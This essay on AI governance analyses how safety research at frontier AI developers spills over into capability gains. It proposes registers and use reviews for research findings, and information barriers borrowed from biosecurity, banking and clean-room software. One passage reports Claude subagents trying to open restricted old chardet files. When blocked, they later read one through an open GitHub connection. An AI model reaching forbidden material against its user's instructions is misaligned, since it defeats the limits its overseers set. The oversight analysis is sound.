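Some of the effort a developer moves from capability to safety still raises capability, because some safety findings improve both. A simple formula illustrates how much this might matter, though nobody has measured its most important number.

Let $s$ be the share of research effort that goes to safety. Let $\sigma$ be the spillover fraction, which is how much a unit of safety effort contributes to capability compared with a unit of capability effort. Then

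$$\text{capability input} = (1-s) + \sigma s$$

and the part of that input that comes from spillover is

$$\frac{\sigma s}{(1-s)+\sigma s}$$

The table assumes that $\sigma$ is 0.3, so ten days of safety research contribute as much to capability as three days of capability research. The first two rows correspond to Anthropic's shares for all AI R&D and for the part that agents directed.

| Safety share $s$ | Direct capability work | Spillover | Total capability input | Part from spillover |
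|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.94 | 0.018 | 0.958 | 2% |
| 12% | 0.88 | 0.036 | 0.916 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 23% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 55% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |

The last column also shows how far capability input would fall if the developer could stop all capability uses of its safety findings. At a safety share of 12%, doing so would reduce capability input by only 4%, which would not be worthwhile if it also slowed safety research noticeably. At 50%, the reduction would be 23%, which could justify much more inconvenience. Above about 77%, the developer would get more capability from its safety research than from its remaining capability research.

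The pattern holds for other values of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, spillover supplies about 1% of capability input at a safety share of 12% and 9% at a share of 50%. If $\sigma$ is 0.6, the figures are 8% and 38%, so separation matters most when a large part of the research effort goes to safety.

### Spillover during a slowdown

A safety share of 50% is far above Anthropic's 6%, but several proposals for slowing AI development would push developers towards the higher figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for developers to coordinate on a slower pace. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that a slowdown would do more good than harm. If one becomes necessary, they want governments to give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads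 the benefits of existing AI.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of such a shift, in which a developer cuts capability R&D from 64% of its total computing to 19% and raises other R&D from 4% to 11%. Most of the remaining computing goes to serving customers. If all the other R&D is safety research, the safety share of R&D rises from about 6% to 37%. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, the part of capability input that comes from spillover rises from 2% to 15%. Spillover would weaken the slowdown only slightly, with capability input falling by 66% instead of the 70% expected under perfect separation.

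Larsen and Dean try to keep spillover low by counting computing as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's method, which moved dual-use computing to the capability side when it served both purposes equally. Under the stricter rule, research on human feedback would almost certainly count as capability work. But someone has to classify the computing before anyone knows what the research will lead to. A reviewer applying this rule to the early work on induction heads could reasonably have classified it as safety research.

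Findings also accumulate during a pause. If a developer did only safety research for six months and $\sigma$ was 0.3, it would finish with findings worth 1.8 months of ordinary capability research. Unless a rule limited their use, the capability teams could adopt all of them as soon as the pause ended, and part of the apparent slowdown would then have been a delay in adoption.

The spillover fraction might rise during a slowdown. A developer with a limit on capability work has an incentive to choose safety projects with useful by-products and to describe borderline projects as safety research. Researchers who have moved from capability teams would also be good at spotting those by-products. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works if companies reframe their activities, and they would rather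 count too much work as capability than too little. The fraction could instead fall if the extra effort went to work with few capability uses, such as searching for prompts that make a model misbehave.

### Weak points of the model

Findings differ enormously in value, which the formula's average doesn't show. Suppose that 99 out of 100 safety findings do nothing for capability and the last one is worth as much as 30 ordinary capability findings. The average spillover fraction is then 0.3, although the typical finding has none. A rule that caught only that one finding would prevent as much spillover as perfect separation. A small safety share makes such a finding less likely but doesn't limit how much it could add to capability.

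Compute is also a poor measure of research effort. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some uses of compute contribute much more to a model's capability than others. Compute totals also leave out the time of good researchers. Compute is still useful in an audit because it can be verified. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company describing it as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D, which is partly why Anthropic tracks it.

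Large training runs distort the comparison further, because they use a lot of computing to produce a model and relatively few findings. If two thirds of Anthropic's capability computing in the sampled week went to such runs, safety research would have used about 16% of the computing left for experiments, rather than 6%. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, the share of capability input that comes from spillover would then rise from 2% to about 5%.

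Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computing as negligible, which is reasonable for limiting computing but works badly for findings. A finding that took as little computing as the twenty-line data filter from the April study can still change a training run that costs many millions of dollars.

Efficiency findings cause a different problem because they multiply the value of the computing used for capability R&D instead of adding to it. In Larsen and Dean's example, the developer cuts the share of its computing used for capability R&D from 64% to 19%. If findings from any source made that computing about 3.4 times as efficient, the developer would return to its old pace without breaking the limit.

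## Reviewing findings before they are used

If nobody decides what a finding may be used for, the first team to use it usually makes that choice by default, and that is the team with spare chips and a ready benchmark. In a use review, the company would decide which uses to allow before any team adopts the finding. No frontier developer has said publicly that it runs such a review, but it could build one from existing practices. Developers already review models, and universities have reviewed risky biology research for more than a decade.

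### Five steps

The review of a finding starts when the company enters it in a register, a searchable list of results. For example, one agent found that training on examples of models checking their own answers makes a model more willing to admit mistakes, and might also make it better at coding. The entry for this finding contains the examples and the code that uses them. It also records the goal in the agent's prompt, the model the agent ran on, the earlier findings the agent built on and which teams have already seen the result. Chen and colleagues' agents already wrote much of this in their mini-papers. Where agents leave only code changes, another model could write the entry from the transcript.

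The next step is to estimate the finding's effect on safety and on capability. One method that takes little compute is to train the same small model with and without the change, then run both copies through fixed sets of safety and capability tests. For this finding, that would show within hours whether coding scores rise. Tests won't reveal much about a discovery like induction heads, so the entry also needs a written judgement of who else in the company would want the result, and why.

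The reviewer then decides which uses to permit, because a plain yes or no would be too crude. The reviewer might let the safety team use the examples freely and let the next model train on them in the mixture the safety team tested, but require a new decision before anyone retunes that mixture for coding. This would guard against a product team dropping the examples in which the model reports that it could not do the task. Most findings would presumably be approved for any use.

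The fourth step is to log the decision, with the reviewer's name, the evidence and any dissent. The last step is to revisit the decision when a larger test changes the evidence, when a team asks for a new use, or after a fixed period. For example, a reviewer who had cleared the discovery of induction heads as pure safety research would have had good reason to revisit that decision once people began designing architectures around them.

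The register would be useful even if a company approved every use, because it would show how many safety findings went on to raise capability and by how much. Nobody has measured this spillover fraction. A developer could therefore begin by recording and classifying findings, and restrict their use only if the results justified it.

### Who decides

Everyone well placed to judge a finding has some reason to judge it wrongly.

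| Possible reviewer | Advantage | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The team that produced the finding | Understands it best | Wants credit for a result that others use |
| The head of the next model | Knows what the recipe needs | Needs the model to score well |
| The safety team | Knows the safety use | Wants its own fixes adopted, and depends on other teams for compute |
| An AI reviewer | Can read every entry | Comes from the same developer, and may be the model that made the finding |
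| The chief executive or a safety officer | Can enforce a decision | Has to weigh it against release dates and revenue |
| The board | Stands outside daily management | Gets most of its information from management |
| An outside evaluator | Has no stake in the launch | Depends on the company for access |

Employee shareholding makes the problem worse. Review committees often require members with a financial interest to step aside, but employees of AI companies usually hold equity, so applying that rule strictly at a frontier developer would disqualify most employees. The developer could at least have each use approved by someone other than the person who benefits most directly from it.

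Stix and colleagues propose two bodies to oversee the internal deployment of AI systems. A technical team would monitor use and enforce the company's policies, while a separate board would supervise the decisions. The same split could work for findings, with a small team handling routine ones and passing contested ones to a board that includes people from outside the company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already sets demanding criteria for outsiders who review the company's risk assessments. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors must also have no close personal relationship with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no stake in its profits, must approve the choice of reviewer.

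Those criteria remove only some conflicts. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing information. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. It thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. So a reviewer who depends on the company for access can still contradict it, at least on a question this broad.

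Reviewing individual findings would require much closer, ongoing access. The best candidates may be the embedded evaluators that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes as having "employee-like access". He writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. They could read the register as entries are added, though he does not list reviewing findings among their tasks.

### What developers' frameworks review today

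Frontier developers publish frameworks for assessing severe risks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one by last December. Every policy METR studied for the first edition, in August 2024, relied on capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help someone develop a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger protection.

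The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and the employee who implements the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve the report and decide what it means for development.

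An automated researcher can therefore come under review, but no clause provides for reviewing its findings. The closest provision is the officer's duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Anthropic could treat adopting a major recipe change as one of these decisions, but the policy doesn't require it to.

The policy does respond to the combined effect of findings. Its threshold for automated R&D can be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not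 meet it. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Such a threshold can show that adopted findings are adding up quickly, but not which ones are responsible.

Two projects on Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, come closer to covering individual findings. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. These records could supply information for a register, but the searches Anthropic describes are for theft and sabotage, not for new uses of a finding.

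Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the other project, a plan to examine a representative sample of the post-training data and rewards for production models. Reviewers would look for "egregious inconsistencies" that Claude itself could detect with Claude's Constitution, the public document on how Claude should behave. The company retired the goal in October. It reported that the check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and that a later re-run had again flagged nothing, so it no longer runs the check routinely.

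The data may have been fine, or the search for glaring conflicts may have been too weak to find subtle ones. Either way, the check concerned Claude's principles, so data that make Claude better at coding would pass. The episode also suggests that busy people would stop running a use review that never changed a decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of model capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The framework's reports on capabilities and safeguards inform decisions about deploying models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. As at Anthropic, one threshold depends on the combined effect of many findings. A model can reach the top level for self-improvement by producing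 a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the 2025 version with covering the risk that a misaligned model causes harm while the company uses it internally. But it argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs. Both points are about models rather than the findings they generate.

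Google DeepMind's third Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, is similar. It sets critical capability levels, including some for speeding up machine-learning research, and extends safety review from public launches to large internal deployments of models that reach those research levels. None of the three frameworks requires anyone to decide how the company may use a particular finding.

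Anthropic is considering a policy update that would preserve human control. It does not currently expect that Claude could safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process. In an earlier filing, the company acknowledged that it had not always noticed significant accelerations in its own development straight away, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Understanding how a model came about seems to require, at a minimum, a record of which findings went into it and who approved them.

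### Dual-use research in the life sciences

Stix and colleagues point out that fields such as chemistry, biology and aviation control how people handle dangerous products, whether or not they reach the market. The nearest precedent for reviewing findings is the US system for "dual-use research of concern", life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm.

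Under the US government's 2014 policy for research institutions, a lead scientist whose project involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins had to report it to an institutional committee of at least five people. The committee checked whether the work might have any of seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or a vaccine less effective, and then whether the danger was serious enough for the work to count as research of concern. Members involved in the project or with a direct financial interest had to step aside.

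If the committee decided that the work was of concern, the institution had 30 days to notify the funding agency and 90 days to submit a draft plan for reducing the risk. The plan could change the experiments, add security, or set out how the team would communicate its results. The agency had 60 days to finalize the plan with the institution, and the committee reviewed it at least once a year.

The legal position became unsettled about ten years later. In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy that covered more pathogens and required federal review before funded work that might create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. It was due to replace the earlier rules on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that restricted funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The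 deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so universities were still applying rules that the government had promised to rewrite.

A case of late review led to this system. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both teams. The government's biosecurity advisers did not examine the results until the teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* in 2011.

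In December 2011, the advisers recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, they voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months. The viruses already existed when the advisers made their first recommendation, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference, so the advisers could only debate what the papers should include. In March 2012, the government also issued its first policy for reviewing such projects while they were under way. A training insight that stays inside a company would not receive even the late check that the H5N1 papers did, because nobody submits it to a journal.

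Some parts of the system would carry over well. A fixed list of triggers spares the committee from judging every project. A developer could draw up its own list, with entries such as findings that cut the cost of training or let a model complete longer tasks. The option of setting conditions short of a ban would also carry over, as would the yearly re-review.

The motives are very different, though. A university committee worries that a stranger will misuse a result, and the university doesn't want that either. At an AI company, the use under review is the company's own legal and profitable business, so a committee that restricts it acts against its employer's financial interests. The government could also withhold research money from an institution that broke the rules, whereas frontier developers get their money from investors and customers.

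The timetable wouldn't carry over either. The 90-day and 60-day periods add up to five months, and at its recent pace Anthropic would finish three or four training runs in that time.

### Ten thousand findings a week

Suppose a developer's agents produce 10,000 findings a week, and 200 of them (2%) are important for capability. An AI classifier reads every entry in the register. It catches 90% of the important findings and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. All these numbers are invented.

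The classifier flags 180 of the 200 important findings and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. The reviewers get 670 flags, of which

$$\frac{180}{180 + 490} \approx 27\%$$

are right. Most flags are wrong because unimportant findings are so much more common, even though the classifier rarely makes a mistake about any one of them.

If each flag takes half an hour to review, the work requires about eight full-time reviewers, compared with 125 to read all 10,000 entries. A frontier developer can afford eight reviewers, and it can also adjust the classifier.

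| Important findings caught | Others wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right | Misses | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 670 | 27% | 20 | 8 |
| 90% | 1% | 278 | 65% | 20 | 3 or 4 |
| 99% | 20% | 2,158 | 9% | 2 | 27 |

Catching nearly everything requires more than three times as many reviewers, and ten out of eleven cases they see are false alarms. People doing that work tend to start approving cases automatically.

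Twenty misses a week add up to about 1,000 a year. Some of these won't matter, because agents often rediscover the same trick, as they did with sycophancy in Chen and colleagues' study, and the classifier may catch another version. But a classifier that fails to recognise an unfamiliar kind of finding will probably miss similar ones too, so it would miss three versions of one finding more often than the 1 time in 1,000 expected if its errors were independent.

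The developer would also struggle to learn how many important findings it was missing. Of the 9,330 entries that the classifier passes each week, 20 are important. A reviewer who checked 200 of these entries at random each week would find an important one about every two weeks, and would need months to tell a good classifier from one that missed twice as many. The reviewer would still have to recognise an important finding on sight, which is hard before anyone has tested it on a large model.

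People and agents may also adapt to the classifier. A team that wants quick approval will learn which descriptions pass, without necessarily writing anything false. An agent that writes its own register entry could do the same if its training rewarded findings the company later used. The classifier should therefore read the code and test results as well as the description.

### Review at adoption

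It would take less work to review findings only once they reach a test on larger models. Most never get past a small-scale test, so reviewing their uses would be wasted effort. If one in 200 reached a larger test, 10,000 findings a week would become 50. Two or three full-time reviewers could spend two hours on each, without using a classifier to filter the findings first.

They would also have better evidence, because the larger-scale test already measures what the change does to a model close to production size. Adding safety and capability benchmarks to that test takes little compute compared with the training itself. The decision fits naturally after the test and before the people responsible for the next model settle its training recipe.

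Much of the capability gain from a training insight arrives only when a model trains on the new recipe, so review at adoption can still control that use. It comes late for controlling who knows about the finding, which is a matter for limits on access. The H5N1 case was different because part of the danger came from the existence of the viruses and the knowledge of how to make them, and review at publication could undo neither.

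Reviewing findings only when the company decides whether to add them to a training recipe would miss some of them. Faster code goes into use as soon as it passes its tests, so the review would also have to cover code merges. A finding can also speed up research without entering a recipe, for instance if agents use it to predict from a small model what will work on a large one. And by the time a finding reaches the recipe decision, the company has spent money testing it and someone is counting on it, so it is harder to refuse.

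A sensible arrangement would record every finding in the register automatically, use the classifier to pick out a few that need early review, and leave review of the rest until adoption. The developer could then set the classifier to produce few false alarms, since the later review would catch many of the findings it missed.

### Safety fixes that cannot wait

The most practical objection to use review is that it would delay safety fixes. If a model is deceiving its users and an agent finds a training change that stops it, the deception continues while the change waits for review. Safety teams might be affected most, because the review exists to examine safety findings that could also be used to improve capabilities.

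The delay from a review depends on when it happens. A one-week review adds no delay if it runs while the finding is already waiting two weeks for compute. When a review does add delay, it affects findings unevenly. Suppose a new training run starts every 30 days and a finding is equally likely to be ready on any day. A two-day review would make it miss the next run about 7% of the time, and a ten-day review about a third of the time. Each miss delays the finding by a month, so the average delay is still only two or ten days, but all of it falls on the findings that miss a run.

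A developer could avoid most of this by approving the safety use at once and reviewing other uses later. Anthropic has a comparable arrangement for new models. Its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" temporarily allow internal use before the alignment audit is complete, provided that the company finishes the audit and seeks approval again within a reasonable period. Later Risk Reports examine these decisions. Temporary approval of a finding would be safer with a fixed expiry date than with a "reasonable period", because developers tend to keep a training change from one model when they train the next.

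If safety findings got a faster review, teams would also submit findings that mainly improve capability. A team could describe a reward that makes a model more persistent as a fix for giving up too early, and the description might be accurate. The reviewer could ask for a measured improvement on a safety test that the team hadn't chosen, and later check how often fast-tracked findings had raised capability more than safety.

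Neither remedy helps when the same change produces both the fix and the capability gain. If OpenAI had approved training on human feedback only to make GPT-3 follow people's intentions, it would still have ended up with a much more useful product, so limiting the approval to safety would have had no practical effect. OpenAI could only take both benefits or neither, and a company that sells models will nearly always take both.

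## Restricting who and what can use a finding

A use review can limit a finding to safety work, but the company then has to stop other teams, and their agents, from using it. Banks and software firms have faced similar problems for decades, and they usually respond with an information barrier, a technically enforced rule that stops one group in an organisation from using what another group knows. AI companies have barriers too, but they built them to keep secrets from competitors.

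### Secrecy inside AI companies

The most detailed public account is a 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, in which Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had found several "compute multipliers". These are changes to a model's architecture that help as much as having more chips would. Anthropic told people about a multiplier only if they needed to know, so only a very small number of people could leak all of the secrets, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. He said that if everyone in a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, the company would be guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy.

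Anthropic was far smaller then and had introduced these measures only months earlier, so the details have probably changed. Similarly, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices.

These rules protect trade secrets but do little to separate safety uses from capability uses. The people who most need to know about a compute multiplier are those training the next model, so need-to-know access gives it to the people who will use it to advance capabilities. Under the same rule, a safety finding would go to anyone with a good reason to want it, including a product team trying to improve its model.

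Amodei also told Patel that interpretability research could in principle help with capabilities, and that if it did, Anthropic might choose not to talk about it. That would keep the gain from competitors while leaving Anthropic free to use it.

### Four kinds of restriction

The examples of models checking their own answers could help with both honesty and coding. A developer that wanted to reserve this finding for safety could restrict who sees it, where it runs, when others may use it, or what they may use it for.

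With need-to-know access, the finding's entry in the register would list the people and agents allowed to open it. This works best for findings that are hard to describe, such as a large dataset, and badly for those short enough to pass on in conversation. Amodei said some of Anthropic's secrets amounted to a one-line equation. Similarly, anyone who hears "train it on self-checking" can try it the same day. Restricting access also slows research, because agents like those in Wen and colleagues' study do better when they can see one another's findings.

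Separating code and compute would give the safety team a repository and a share of the chips that product teams' training jobs could not reach. Nobody could then adopt the examples by accident, or by merging a branch without reading it. But a product team that knows the idea can generate its own examples, and a twenty-line data filter takes minutes to retype. The safety team would also have to maintain a second copy of the training system. As that copy gradually diverged from the real one, the team's results would become a less reliable guide to the model the company sells.

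A time-limited hold would let the safety team use the examples now and everyone else use them in, say, six months. That would give the safety team time to finish its tests before a product team starts adjusting the mixture. Its effect on capability depends on how fast findings accumulate. If a developer makes 100 findings a month, then after five years it has 6,000 and can use 5,400 of them, so the hold withholds 10%. If the total instead doubles every $d$ months, a hold of $h$ months leaves

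$$\text{share available} = 2^{-h/d}$$

If a company holds each finding for six months and its total number of findings doubles every six months, half of everything it has ever found is on hold. Its capability teams are then using the findings of six months ago, but new ones reach them as fast as before. A hold slows the pace only if the held findings would have sped up research itself.

Permitting a finding's use only for certain purposes is the most precise restriction and the hardest to enforce. The developer could tag the examples and have its training system refuse any job that lacked permission to use them. But the system can't check why someone wants to run a job, and the training run for the main model serves every purpose at once. An agent could also write new examples of the same kind, which would carry no tag.

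A developer can enforce a narrower restriction by approving only one exact version of a training mixture. The system would store a digital fingerprint of the version that the safety team tested. If a product team removed the examples in which the model admits it can't complete a task, the fingerprint would change and the training job would stop until someone reviewed the new version.

### Information barriers in investment banks

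Bankers who advise on a takeover know about it before the public does, and traders at the same firm could profit from that information. Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act therefore requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves) to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of such information. A firm can violate this requirement by having inadequate policies, even if nobody can show that a trader misused the information.

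Proskauer's *Broker-Dealer Concepts* (2012), a law firm's summary of a report by Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff, describes how firms separate their staff. "Private-side" groups, such as merger advisers, routinely handle confidential information. They usually sit apart from everyone else and may not trade in the securities they have that information about. "Public-side" groups sell and trade. A compliance team called the control room works between the two. It hears about each deal and, if it judges that the information could move a price, puts the company on a monitoring list. Other compliance staff then look for suspicious trades in the company's securities.

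The report drew on examinations of 19 firms, including six of the largest. Bankers and traders often talked informally and left no record. Some senior executives were "above the wall", meaning they received confidential information without monitoring or restrictions. Many of them also managed sales and trading. Some firms did not systematically review transfers from the private side to the public side, and a few private-side offices had glass walls.

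*Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012) adds that deal teams were sometimes slow to tell the control room about a deal, and that people with two jobs could weaken the barrier. SEC staff also wanted firms to record why they had judged a deal unimportant, since that judgement might look wrong later. In a use review, reviewers would likewise need to record why they cleared a finding as harmless.

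In a more recent case, a barrier allegedly failed because staff shared logins. Virtu Americas executed trades for large institutions and also traded for itself. In *Virtu Financial Inc. and Virtu Americas LLC*, the SEC alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019, almost anyone at the firm could open a database of customers' completed trades using two widely known and frequently shared sets of login details. The firm agreed to a $2.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025). Investment Executive reports a further allegation that Virtu did not track who opened the data and so can't determine whether its traders used it. An AI company whose agents share one account would likewise have trouble determining which agents had opened a finding.

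Banks also separate people to protect their judgement. About twenty years ago, regulators punished 12 firms for publishing biased stock research to please investment-banking clients. The settlement required a chaperone for every communication between analysts and bankers. The SEC recently agreed to end that requirement, and *Time to Move On*, by Robert Cook, defends the decision. Cook isn't neutral, because he runs FINRA, the industry body whose own rule remains in force, but his main example is good. When firms competed for work on a 2014 share offering, analysts broke the rules both at firms that had to use chaperones and at one that didn't.

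Chaperoning can also fail when a firm doesn't consistently enforce its own rules. Janney Montgomery Scott's policy allowed only compliance staff to chaperone such meetings, but the SEC found that the firm had not always enforced it. The firm paid $850,000 over this and other lapses, without admitting the findings, according to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal.

FINRA's rule also bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. These restrictions would transfer well to AI companies. A developer could bar the person leading work on its next model from setting the pay of anyone who reviews findings for that model, and the rule would work without anyone having to keep a secret.

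The rest of the bank's system transfers less well. Each trade leaves a record with a name, a time and a security, which compliance staff can check against a list. A training insight can enter a recipe as an engineer's new idea, with no record of its source. A bank's information also stops being secret when the company announces the deal, whereas a good training method may stay useful for years. And a bank can carry out a merger without telling its traders, but keeping a training insight from the engineers who train models could prevent its proper use.

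### Clean rooms in software

Software companies developed a different barrier, the clean room, to imitate a competitor's product without copying its code. One team studies the original and describes what it does. Another team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in 1983 and 1984 to make software that let other companies' computers run IBM PC programs. According to *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*, Phoenix's engineers had never read IBM's reference manuals.

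A clean room can even fix the effects of a leak. A programmer who left Computer Associates for its competitor Altai kept a listing of Adapter, a program that saved Computer Associates from writing separate versions of its products for different IBM operating systems. According to Digital Law Online, he saw that Altai had the same problem and used the listing to write a similar program. About 30% of the first version came from Adapter.

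Altai used that code from 1985 until Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai then removed the programmer from the project, locked away his copy of the listing, and had eight other programmers rewrite the copied parts, according to CaseBriefsCo. The court found that the new version did not infringe Computer Associates' copyright.

Altai still had a program that did what Adapter did. Copyright protects how a program is written but not the idea behind it, so a clean room keeps out copied text and lets the idea through. With a training insight, the idea is usually what matters. A product team that received a description of the self-checking examples and wrote its own would follow clean-room procedure perfectly and still gain the full capability benefit.

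Another case shows how hard it can be to prove a leak. Intel accused the Japanese company NEC of copying its microcode, the instructions built into a chip. An engineer who had the hardware but neither company's code wrote a version from scratch as evidence. Tech Monitor reported that NEC found the result very similar to Intel's code, while Intel saw significant differences. The judge ruled in 1989 that NEC had not infringed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*.

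Similar code may just mean there are few good solutions. AI agents working on the same problem also tend to arrive at the same answers, as they did with sycophancy in Chen and colleagues' study. If a restricted method appeared in a product team's recipe, an auditor without access records could not tell whether someone had leaked it or an agent had found it independently.

### When the researcher is a model

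In early 2026 Dan Blanchard tried something like a clean-room rewrite with an AI system. For over 12 years he had maintained chardet, a widely used library that detects the character encoding of text. He wanted to release it under a less restrictive licence, so over five days he had Claude rewrite it in an empty repository, with instructions not to look at the old code.

Claude's training had included the old code. When Blanchard asked it to describe chardet from memory, it explained most of the architecture correctly, but it got one formula wrong, left out several components and invented names for parts that had none.

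Claude's subagents, the helper agents it starts for parts of a task, also looked for the old code. On the first day, one tried to list the files in Blanchard's local copy. He refused permission, then blocked a second command it tried. The attempts stopped when he moved the new project to a folder away from the old one. Two days later, subagents used a GitHub connection to read all of a 567-line file from the old version. They were checking how some old settings behaved, though nobody had told them to read the file, and the permissions he had set didn't prevent it.

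Blanchard points out that Claude had already written the core of the new library by then, and that he had written most of that file himself. He also directed Claude to a few of his other old files. A plagiarism checker found an average similarity of 0.04% between the new version and the one before it. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original library, rejects the claim of independence because of the exposure to his code. Corbet adds that a model can easily rewrite code in a different style, which would defeat a similarity check without making the new code independent.

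The chardet code was public and Blanchard was working alone, so the case is only an analogy for a frontier developer. But it shows that a written instruction alone does not block an agent with tools from getting access. Blocking access worked when he did it, and the leak came through a connection he had left open.

Inside a company, a finding could cross a barrier in several ways.

| Route | Documented | Inferred |
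|---|---|---|
| Both teams use the same model | Anthropic uses Claude for safety research and for its production code | Little passes this way unless something stores what the model learned |
| Agents share notes | Agents in the studies by Wen, Chen and their colleagues read one another's results | Notes pass between safety and capability teams |
| Agents fetch restricted files | Subagents read old chardet code against instructions | The same happens with restricted findings inside a developer |
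| A new model trains on research records | Claude could describe chardet because its training data included the code | A model learns a restricted finding from internal records and suggests it to another team |

Using the same model for both teams is less risky than it sounds, because a model's parameters don't change while people use it. Claude doesn't remember a safety team's session when a product team starts a new one. This makes an agent easier to isolate than a banker, who remembers past projects. The risk comes from what the company saves, such as shared notes, search indexes and transcripts.

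Training on those transcripts would be the hardest route to detect. Suppose a safety agent records in its transcript that the self-checking examples also raised coding scores. The company trains its next model on thousands of such transcripts to make it a better researcher. A product team then asks the new model how to improve its coding data, and the model suggests self-checking examples. The finding has reached the product team without anyone passing it on, and the model may be unable to identify the source of its suggestion.

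These records show expert research step by step, so developers have a motive to train on them. A model trained on them may or may not remember one finding well enough to suggest it. Claude's memory of chardet was imperfect even though the code had been on the internet for many years, and a result that appears in a single transcript would presumably be harder to recall. But agents that copy each other's findings leave many versions of the same result, which would make it easier to learn.

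A developer could remove restricted findings from a new model's training data, but this would also make the model worse at the safety research the findings came from. To test for leaks, the developer could train one small model with the restricted records and another without them, then ask both for ideas many times. If the restricted method came up much more often in the first model's answers, the records were probably the source. A log of which data each model was trained on would also help. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should disclose how their internal models relate to public ones, partly because this makes it easier to trace how capabilities and behaviours pass from one generation to the next.

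### A safety fix has to reach the main model

Most safety findings about training help users only if the company uses them to train its main model, so even a barrier with no leaks would block the safety benefit along with the capability gain. If the self-checking examples stay with the safety team, the model that millions of people use will keep hiding its mistakes. Adding the examples to the main recipe would also give that model whatever coding ability comes with them.

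The difficulty is smaller for findings that check a model without changing it. A probe that detects deception can run alongside the model without anyone training on its output. Restricting its use may even be necessary for safety. Amodei argued in the Patel interview that developers should never train a model to look good to interpretability tools, because the tools would then stop being an independent check. He compared them to a test set, which loses its value if people look at it too often. A company could reasonably keep such tools away from whoever designs the training rewards, much as Chen and colleagues kept the test questions from their agents.

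A barrier can also do harm if it keeps capability findings from safety staff. Amodei said that safety and scaling are intertwined, because safety methods often need very capable models to work at all. In 2018 he and others at OpenAI proposed having models debate each other so that a person could judge the better argument, but the quality of the models limited attempts to do this. A safety team that couldn't see what its company had learned about training would test its methods on outdated models. A barrier should therefore let safety staff see capability findings, even if it doesn't let capability staff see everything in return.

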